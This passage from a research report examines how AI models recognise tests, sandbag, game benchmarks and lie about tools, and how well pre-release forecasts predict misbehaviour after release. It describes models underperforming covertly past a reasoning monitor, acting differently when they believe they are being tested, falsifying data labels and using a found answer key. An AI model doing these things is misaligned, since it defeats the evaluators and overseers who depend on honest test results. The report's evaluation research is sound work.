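where P_T is the rate of some behaviour under test-like conditions and P_D is its rate on the same tasks under conditions like those of deployment. In their example, a model schemes in 5 percent of test runs, and the developer claims that it will do so at most 10 percent of the time in deployment. If other evidence indicates that testing lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the deployment rate is 25 percent and the claim is false.

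If a model behaves differently when tested, more testing of the same kind makes the estimate of its deployment behavior more precise but no more accurate. Adding realistic runs doesn't help if the developer reports only a single average across all runs. With equal numbers of ordinary tests and realistic runs, a model that misbehaves in every ordinary test and no realistic run averages 50 percent, the same as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

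A model that succeeds at an attack in a test has the ability to carry it out, even if it recognised the test, so test recognition casts doubt only on low results. These include low rates of misbehaviour, which measure propensity (what a model tends to do), and low scores on dangerous-capability tests, which measure what it can do. There is good evidence that recognising a test changes a model's propensities. The evidence that it lowers capability scores is much weaker, and most of it comes from models that researchers told or trained to underperform.

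### How often models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

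Asking a model directly probably overstates how often it would notice a test by itself, and Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The benchmark also doesn't measure how well models distinguish evaluations from real attacks, which matters for dangerous capabilities. Its real transcripts came from ordinary chats and coding sessions, but users attempting an attack may make requests that look as artificial as an evaluator's, and a model that can't tell the two apart can't treat them differently.

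Other researchers count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an online overview, puts the rate at 1 to 3 percent in behavioural audits of models before Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later figures are higher, and several come from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception.

| Model | Setting | Runs with stated awareness | Reported by |
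|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo's scheming tests | up to a third | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Behavioural audits | 10–15% | *where we are on evaluation awareness* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One alignment evaluation | about 9% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage | 27.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, same reasoning effort | Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage | 41.1% | OpenAI |
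| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage | 50.6% | OpenAI |

Only the last three rows are comparable, because the other rows come from different tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than the company's earlier models to say that it is being tested.

Models may recognise more tests than they mention. Anthropic has a method for describing a model's internal states in words. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic used it to find signs of recognition in about 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16 percent of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. SWE-bench Verified measures ability, whereas most of the figures in the table come from tests of behaviour.

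### Changing the recognition and watching the behaviour

To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to alter that recognition while keeping the task the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this in their work on covert behaviour, in which a model conceals or misrepresents what it is doing. Covert behaviour became more common when they suppressed the models' reasoning about tests and rarer when they introduced such reasoning. They had also trained models not to scheme, which reduced covert behaviour but made the models more aware of their situation. As Vishwarupe and colleagues point out, part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

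*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reviews two studies from 2026 that extend this result. Aranguri and Bloom found that stating awareness of being tested made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark. Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on invented documents about how people design evaluations, and the models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without mentioning a test.

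A more direct method is steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found a pattern in these numbers associated with a model's awareness of being tested, then strengthened or weakened it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites the work as evidence that this awareness affects how readily models comply with harmful requests.

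Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous, because some models comply more readily when real consequences seem absent. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often reasoned that the environment might be a simulation, but AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly identified a simulation, the exercise overstates the danger.

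This uncertainty can make even a large difference hard to interpret. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a rate about 200 times lower. But Apollo had only three days for its tests and often saw Astra state that it was being tested. OpenAI reports Apollo's view that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Apollo also couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it couldn't check whether the older model had been less aware of being tested. An outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of another frontier model because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

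### When recognition changes little

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that when open-weight reasoning models stated that they were being tested, this had little effect on their benchmark behaviour. They compared the models' own responses with and without such statements, and also inserted statements into the models' reasoning. This is good evidence that the statements themselves have little effect, but weaker evidence about the effect of recognising a test, because the inserted text would give no new information to a model that had already recognised the test without saying so.

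Other results support this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, an independent analysis of 32,000 runs on six models, found that prompt framing predicted changes in refusals better than models' stated awareness of being tested did, though this is only a correlation. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) studied how openly models acknowledge the influence of preferences mentioned by a user or a tool. Stated awareness didn't explain the difference between the two sources, and excluding runs that contained it widened the difference in three models.

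Uuk and colleagues go further in their review of evidence about loss of control, rating situational awareness, the broader ability that includes recognising tests, as "weakly implausible". The methodologically strongest study they found counts against it. However, their review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and more generous scoring could change the rating to weakly plausible.

The findings may conflict because researchers tested different models and measured different behaviours. If so, developers would have to find out, for each new model and each behaviour, whether recognising a test changes what the model does.

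### Scores below a model's ability

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the dangerous case for a capability test. A model can sandbag without scheming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) explains that developers could cause it by accident, for example with superficial training that stops a model from showing dangerous knowledge without removing it. Training a model not to refuse openly could also teach it to give poor answers instead. Someone could also deliberately train a model to underperform.

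OpenAI measured how well its models could deliberately underperform when told to. Astra lowered its accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol also lowered its accuracy. On an internal programming test, Astra underperformed when told to, but GPT-5.6 Sol didn't.

A drop of 16 points would matter on a real evaluation. In one of OpenAI's tests of laboratory protocols, Astra scored 45 percent after the adjustment for refusals, 9 points below the danger threshold. OpenAI still treated the model as High because it scored above the thresholds on three other tests.

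OpenAI also had a second model read the reasoning for signs of underperformance. When OpenAI told the models to hide the underperformance, this monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's cases on WMDP and nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On the programming test it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. But Astra was following instructions throughout. When OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning but didn't ask it to hide anything, the monitor did about as well as before.

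Examples without such instructions are scarce. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which some models strategically underperformed as part of spontaneous scheming. The best-documented recent case of recognition affecting a capability test is one that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it, which inflates a score instead of lowering it.

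Sandbagging, like weak elicitation, could affect every test in a suite at once, so passing more tests of the same kind can't rule it out. The developer would need separate evidence about whether the model sandbags.

### Why stated awareness is a poor guide

Developers often check whether a model's reasoning mentions a test, which is the easiest evidence to collect. Heidari and colleagues compared this check with a probe, a simple tool that classifies a model's internal activity. In all six open-weight models they studied, the probe distinguished test prompts from real ones at some layer of the network, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale as EvalDetectBench. Yet a grading model found no stated awareness of being tested in at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to an honesty benchmark. The probe was also almost no help in predicting which prompts would lead a model to mention a test,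 with a correlation below 0.19 in every case.

The measured rate of stated awareness depends heavily on how the grader works. The grader originally scored responses from 0 to 3, with instructions to choose the lower score when unsure, and about 3 to 6 percent of responses from the trained versions of the Olmo models scored above zero. When Heidari and colleagues had responses from the same models graded from 0 to 100, 57 to 67 percent scored above zero. A developer could therefore report that stated awareness is rare or common without changing the model.

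A rise in how often a model mentions being tested can also mislead. Claude Mythos Preview commented on being in a test about 30 percent more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, the increase came more from extra refusals and how the model phrased them than from a large change in its reasoning about tests. The same model also acted on awareness that did not appear in its reasoning, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, so counting its comments can understate its awareness.

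Missing traces may become more common as models need to write down less of their reasoning. AISI estimated that without any written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Memorised problems may have inflated Astra's result, but a gap that large suggests that its written reasoning will reveal less about what it has inferred.

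### Realistic tests and internal checks

One remedy is to make tests harder for models to recognise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Removing instructions that asked models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this awareness even in capable models. Evaluators may therefore gain more from choosing a task that somebody would ask for than from adding convincing emails and file names. They can also measure how recognisable each test is. For some benchmarks in EvalDetectBench, three leading models assigned an average probability above 83 percent that the benchmark was an evaluation.

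Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations, but Astra still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of OpenAI's replays. The most dangerous tasks are the hardest to make realistic because developers have few real examples to copy. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that some tasks exist only as tests, so nobody can construct a deployment version for comparison. They recommend labelling claims based on such tests as undetermined.

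Evaluators with access to a model's internals can instead try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. This was a positive control, because they knew what behaviour the adjustment should reveal. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes another positive control, a model trained to print a section sign (§) whenever it recognises an evaluation and never to mention the test in words. Researchers can use it to check whether a detector finds recognition that ordinary readers of the text would miss.

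Detectors that work on such models may still fail on others. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found that probes mostly responded to the standard layout of benchmark questions and failed on free-form prompts. Heidari and colleagues tried to avoid this by building their probe from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluator. But they tested it on benchmark questions and real chats, which also differ in layout, so layout may still explain some of its success.

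Steering has a further weakness in capability tests, because it can damage the model. At some settings, one model in Heidari and colleagues' study returned empty responses. A higher score under steering would be strong evidence that the original score was too low. An unchanged or lower score is harder to interpret, because the damage can hide an ability that steering would otherwise have revealed.

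Evaluators can also test for underperformance directly. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives a model harmless questions twice, once plainly and once with a note describing them as a dangerous-capability evaluation. The questions are equally difficult both times, so a lower score with the note points to underperformance, even if the model's true ability is unknown. The researchers tried this on a model they had instructed to underperform. A model without such instructions might not react to the note.

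Psychologists use a different check for patients who may be faking an impairment, which is to look for scores well below chance. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions will average 25 correct answers, and will get 12 or fewer only about once in a thousand attempts. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* tried this check on small language models that researchers had told to underperform, but the models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. The check would also have missed Astra's instructed score of 68.9 percent, which is far above chance. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test on an agent's whole sequence of scores, based on a mathematical model in which testing stops once the agent appears too dangerous.

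Evaluators can use fine-tuning to recover an ability without first proving that the model was hiding it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) lists training among the main methods for recovering withheld capabilities, and notes that internal probes for deception work differently from model to model and generalise poorly. But training on a task usually requires examples of good performance or a way to score attempts. Evaluators have both for hacking puzzles but neither for a weapons project that nobody has completed.

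## Comparing forecasts with what happened after release

Few published studies include both a forecast made before a model's release and a measurement of the same quantity afterwards. The largest, from OpenAI, covers everyday misbehaviour in ChatGPT, such as inventing facts. In biology, experts have forecast the results of a laboratory trial. For cyberattacks, there are reports of misuse but apparently no forecasts to compare them with.

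### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
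4. Have another model grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories it tracked, 11 concern harmful content, such as harassment, and nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools. In "calculator hacking", for example, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something.

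The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best test, because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
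| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across all the deployments. The method correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, but calculator hacking was 21 times as frequent as forecast.

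### How much the simulation added

Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with those of two simpler methods. One used the "challenging prompts" from OpenAI's system cards, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92 percent), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54 percent). With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

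Three of the six misses with the challenging prompts were on extremism, where the prompts were too insensitive to detect the changes in real use. Every model passed every extremism prompt, so the forecast was no change each time, but the rate in real use changed by a factor of 2.5 to 18.

The other simple method was to assume that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was no better overall than this method. Its forecasts were closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about the large changes, which a forecast of no change can't predict. But nobody knows before release which categories will change, so a developer can't use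 the simulation only where it works best.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across 60 pairs. Almost any sensible forecast would correlate well with the outcome, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

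The timing of the forecasts weakens the evidence a little. The researchers registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after release but before seeing the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors, and both corrections made their method look worse. They therefore don't treat its advantage over the challenging prompts as confirmed.

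### Mostly too low

The paper's usual measure of error is the larger of forecast ÷ outcome and outcome ÷ forecast. It equals 2 whether a forecast is double the true rate or half of it, although a forecast that is too low is more dangerous in a release decision.

For GPT-5.4, the forecast was too low in 12 categories, too high in 7 and right in 1. All nine forecasts that missed by more than a factor of 1.5 were too low. Seven of the nine estimates from the challenging prompts were also too low, so choosing difficult prompts didn't make the forecasts err on the high side.

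If such an error is stable, a developer can correct for it. Harassment was 1.8 times as common as forecast for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 times for GPT-5.2. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by the average of these two ratios would have given about 68 per 100,000, much closer to the actual 63 than the uncorrected 37. But the forecast for hateful content was too low for GPT-5.1, too high for GPT-5.2 and too low again for GPT-5.4, so the same correction would have removed only a small part of the GPT-5.4 error.

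### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people start having different conversations, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers ran a second replay after release. This time GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own deployment, which gives

forecast ÷ outcome = (forecast ÷ second replay) × (second replay ÷ outcome)

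The first ratio on the right compares old conversations with new ones in the same simulated environment. The second compares the simulated environment with the real one on the same kind of conversation. The two errors can cancel, so if using old conversations halved the predicted rate and using a simulated environment doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software, since changed by OpenAI, that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's own. In engineering terms, this is closer to a failure of verification than of validation, and it should be easier to fix. But the second replay needs conversations with the released model, so a developer can't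 run this check before deciding whether to release it.

Changes in the conversations may matter less if developers use recent conversations. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions could explain some of this.

Tools make a realistic environment harder to build. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions that depend on files and websites, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of its employees' coding sessions. A third model then tried to tell the real session from the simulated one. It chose wrongly only 11.6 percent of the time when the simulating model had no extra information. When that model had the original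 session, the code and a database of past tool responses, the error rate rose to 49.5 percent, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing. The paper includes forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this setting, but it compares simulated rates with real ones only for GPT-5.4, the model that had produced the original sessions.

### Whether the model could tell

Models are also less likely to recognise a test when it replays real conversations. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of the records from each group of conventional tests as evaluations. It gave the same label to 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. In the conventional alignment tests, the model dwelt on how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 62 to 76 percent of runs. It did so in 0.12 percent of real conversations, and the rate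 in simulated ones was within a factor of 2.6 of that.

This makes it unlikely that the simulation's errors arose because the model recognized it was being tested. It doesn't help with most dangerous-capability tests, which have few real conversations to replay.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with OpenAI's data. Forecasts based on WildChat were still right about which of two models would misbehave less in 64 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Old conversations with much weaker models were therefore somewhat useful for forecasting how new models would behave.

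Outside researchers also can't read the models' private reasoning, which the graders used to judge misaligned behaviour. Without it, the average error for those categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Interpolation between similar deployments

Each pair of forecast and outcome gives one value of the discrepancy in Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation, and OpenAI now has 60 of these values. Very few AI developers have published anything comparable. But the values all come from similar conditions, because each forecast is about the next model in the same series, in the same product, with mostly the same users.

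The outcomes for GPT-5.4 also cover only the second and third weeks after release, when people may not yet have discovered what the new model could do. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. The replayed messages come from people who were talking to an older model and had no reason to ask for things it couldn't do.

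The sample may contain no attackers, because someone planning a crime has good reasons to use OpenAI's models in ways the sample excludes. It leaves out conversations with attached files, ChatGPT's temporary chats, business accounts, use through the API, and anyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

The same grading model produced both the forecasts and the measured outcomes. If it missed half of all harassment both before and after release, the forecasts would look just as accurate. The comparison therefore tests whether simulated traffic resembles real traffic, but it doesn't establish how much misbehaviour there is.

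OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurred once in ten million replies, a simulation of a million replies would have about a 10 percent chance of containing one. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. In 700,000 real conversations, a behaviour with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 should appear about 20 times, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is at most 0.5 percent. The researchers assumed that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times, and it found nothing new in GPT-5.4. Their only evidence for that assumption is that the audit detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which they already knew about.

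OpenAI also used production-like traffic to estimate GPT-5.5's rates of disallowed content before release. As more models are released, the record of forecasts and outcomes will become a better guide to ordinary misbehaviour, but it won't show how well anyone can predict the most that a determined user could do with a model.

### What biology benchmarks suggested and what novices did

The trial with 153 novices tested something closer to a dangerous capability. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A benchmark score alone can't predict how many novices will succeed in a laboratory, so someone has to judge how the two are related. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including experts and 30 superforecasters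 (people with a record of accurate predictions), to forecast how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, even though they knew the work best. If the forecast of 27 percent had been right, about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have finished, but only four did. The typical forecast of success with AI was therefore clearly too high.

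The trial provides much weaker evidence about how much difference AI made. The forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25. The measured ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so a doubling remains possible. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* estimates that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, because so few people in either group succeeded.

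There were also signs of a modest benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it. After seeing the results, the researchers decided to pool all five tasks, and they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that AI probably didn't have a large effect.

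Benchmarks were a better guide to computer-based work than to laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which used many of the same models, novices with AI did far better than those without it. They also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. Manual skill is the obvious explanation for the difference, and it fits with the laboratory trial, where participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

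However, part of the problem was bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task began with choosing which pieces of DNA to join, a step that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 (21 percent) went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so for them the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 percent. People who got the plan right may also have been better in the laboratory, in which case 41 percent would be too optimistic for the rest.

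Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had hindered participants. The 2025 gap between benchmark and laboratory results is therefore a poor estimate of the current gap. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating any single trial as evidence about one combination of model, task and users.

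A trial can also understate what people will do with a model after release. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers points out that participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and that other companies may need months to build useful tools around it. Forty percent of the participants who had access to AI never uploaded a photograph, though a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it.

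Even a perfect trial would not show whether laboratory success leads to actual harm. Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, rising to 0.7 percent if a new trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without. This gives an explicit rule for predicting harm from a trial result, which is more than most system cards offer, but the rule rests on opinion and nobody can check it in time. Repeating the trial in 2026 could test another of their predictions, that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed in it.

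### Cyber evaluations and observed misuse

Cybersecurity should be the easiest field in which to compare tests with outcomes, because evaluators test models on attacks like those criminals carry out. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence, based on AI companies' own security analyses, that criminals and groups associated with governments use AI tools in real attacks. But no published study seems to compare a model's scores before release with what attackers then did with that model.

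The reports can't easily fill this gap. They cover only attacks that somebody detected and traced to an AI system, and they don't include how many people tried and failed. Like the self-driving companies' disengagement figures, they lack a common measure of exposure. They also rarely show whether the attackers would have succeeded without AI.

Safeguards complicate the comparison. Evaluators often test a model with its refusals removed, while attackers use a version that refuses some requests, from a company that closes suspicious accounts. If misuse is milder than evaluators expected from the tests, the tests may have overstated the model's ability or the safeguards may have worked. An attack that succeeds despite the safeguards is easier to interpret. If the attackers depended on the model and the developer had concluded that it couldn't help with such an attack, the developer was wrong.

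### Errors in opposite directions

The direction of an error seems to depend on which step of the prediction it comes from.

| Step | Example | Test or forecast was |
|---|---|---|
| From one set-up to a better one | Meta reported 5 percent success on a memory attack, and Google's researchers then reached 100 percent | Too low |
| From simulated to real conversations | Calculator hacking, 1.7 against 35.2 per 100,000 | Usually too low |
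| From benchmarks to ordinary work | Task lengths 33 and 41 times as long as in two companies' own use | Too high |
| From a model's ability to a novice's results | 27 percent of novices forecast to succeed with AI, 5.2 percent did | Too high |

These are only a few cases, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Evaluators tend to miss part of a model's ability, and obstacles left out of the tests keep people from using all of that ability.

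A dangerous-capability prediction usually involves both steps, and their errors can offset each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20 percent of tests but would succeed in 60 percent with better elicitation. If novices using the model reach a fifth of that higher rate, 12 percent of them succeed, and the test result overstates the danger. If better tools later let them reach half of it, 30 percent succeed, and the same result understates the danger, even though the model hasn't changed. For an expert who needs no help with the rest of the project, the success rate could be close to 60 percent.

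## Deciding what to claim and what to do where evidence runs out

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before they know whether their tests overstate or understate the danger. A hypothetical example shows how they might use test scores to make that decision.

### An intrusion exercise with no successes

Evaluators build a simulated company network and tell an agent to reach a protected database. The attack has 12 steps, each depending on the one before. The evaluators run the agent 60 times, half with the standard token budget and half with ten times as many tokens. It never reaches the database. On average it completes 3 steps with the standard budget and 4 with the larger one.

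With no successes in 60 attempts, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate, averaged over both budgets, is 4.9 percent. The larger budget had only 30 runs, so its bound is 9.5 percent. Neither bound rules out success by an attacker who can keep trying. At a success rate of 4.9 percent, 50 independent attempts would have a 92 percent chance of at least one success.

The developer wants to know what a criminal group could do with a thousand times the standard budget. Under a steady-growth rule, every tenfold increase adds one step:

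steps completed = 3 + log₁₀(budget ÷ standard budget)

This predicts 6 steps. Under a hard-step rule, the agent can complete the first 4 steps with enough tokens but lacks a skill that step 5 requires. It will stay at 4 steps until it or someone else solves step 5, and it may then complete all 12.

Both rules fit the two averages exactly, but this is weak evidence for either, because a straight line fits any two points and the hard-step rule puts the obstacle wherever the agent stopped. The logs might help, since a run that got past step 5 would count against the hard-step rule. But if every run with the larger budget ended during step 5, some because they ran out of tokens and others after repeating the same failed attack, either rule could still be right.

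The five conditions for trusting a prediction beyond the data give a poor result here:

| Condition | In the intrusion case |
|---|---|
| A trusted theory covers both the tests and the prediction | Partly. Nobody can finish this exercise without passing step 5, but a real network may have other routes |
| The weaker parts stay within their tested range | No. Evaluators measured a tenfold increase in budget, and the prediction involves a thousandfold one |
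| The model represents error at its source | No. Neither rule includes any uncertainty about step 5 or about elicitation |
| The tests are sensitive to whatever the prediction depends on | No. An agent that needed only one more tool to finish would also have failed all 60 times |
| No important phenomenon is missing | Unknown. Nobody tested agents that share their work, or people who take over at step 5 |

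The developer can still make a useful claim, but a much narrower one than a reader might take from "0 out of 60".

| Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|
| This version of the agent, working alone with the tools we gave it and up to ten times the standard budget, completes this exercise in less than 9.5 percent of attempts (95 percent confidence). | The agent cannot carry out a multi-step intrusion. |

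The broader claim may be true. These tests just don't give much reason to believe it.

Some evaluators already write narrow claims. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain. In its summary, METR dates the observations to September 23, says they rely on API access and some information from Anthropic, and refers readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information.

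Most published results omit details that such a claim needs. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5 percent of the scores lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template or the maximum number of tokens. For 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's threshold of 5 percent in about half of cases. The audit covers AI benchmarks in general, so dangerous-capability tests may be better or worse documented. But outsiders need to know the tested budget to judge whether a prediction stays within it.

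### Replacing an assumption with a precaution

A developer who can't support the broader claim can gather better evidence or make the decision depend less on the claim. Each of the six common ways to do this replaces a different assumption.

| Response | In the intrusion case | Assumption it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Test nearer to the intended use | Use much larger budgets, or start the agent after step 5 | The effect of budget continues as measured |
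| Add a safety margin | Require extra safeguards at 6 steps instead of 12 | The prediction is exact |
| Restrict tools or users | Cap each account's tokens and offer hacking tools only to vetted security teams | Users will do no better than the evaluators did |
| Release in stages | Give 200 security firms access before anyone else | The evaluators foresaw how people would use the agent |
| Monitor | Look for attempts at step 5 in real use | The tests missed nothing dangerous |
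| Set triggers for retesting | Test again after any update, or when any public tool gets past step 5 | The result stays true |

Testing nearer to the intended use can be expensive. If one standard run costs one unit, the original 60 runs cost 330 units. A dozen runs at a hundred times the standard budget would cost 1,200 units, and a single run at a thousand times would cost 1,000. Starting the agent on a copy of the network where someone has already completed step 5 would be far cheaper, at 20 units for twenty standard runs. If the agent finished in 12 of them, the developer would know that solving this one step for the agent could take it from no successes to about 60 percent, but not how likely anyone is to solve it.

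In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. By September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further evaluations had convinced the company that it did. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

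A safety margin works if the error is limited. Under the steady-growth rule, a thousandfold increase in budget adds 3 steps, so a developer who acts at 6 steps has a margin larger than that. Under the hard-step rule, the agent could jump from 4 steps to 12, and the developer would get no warning from such a margin.

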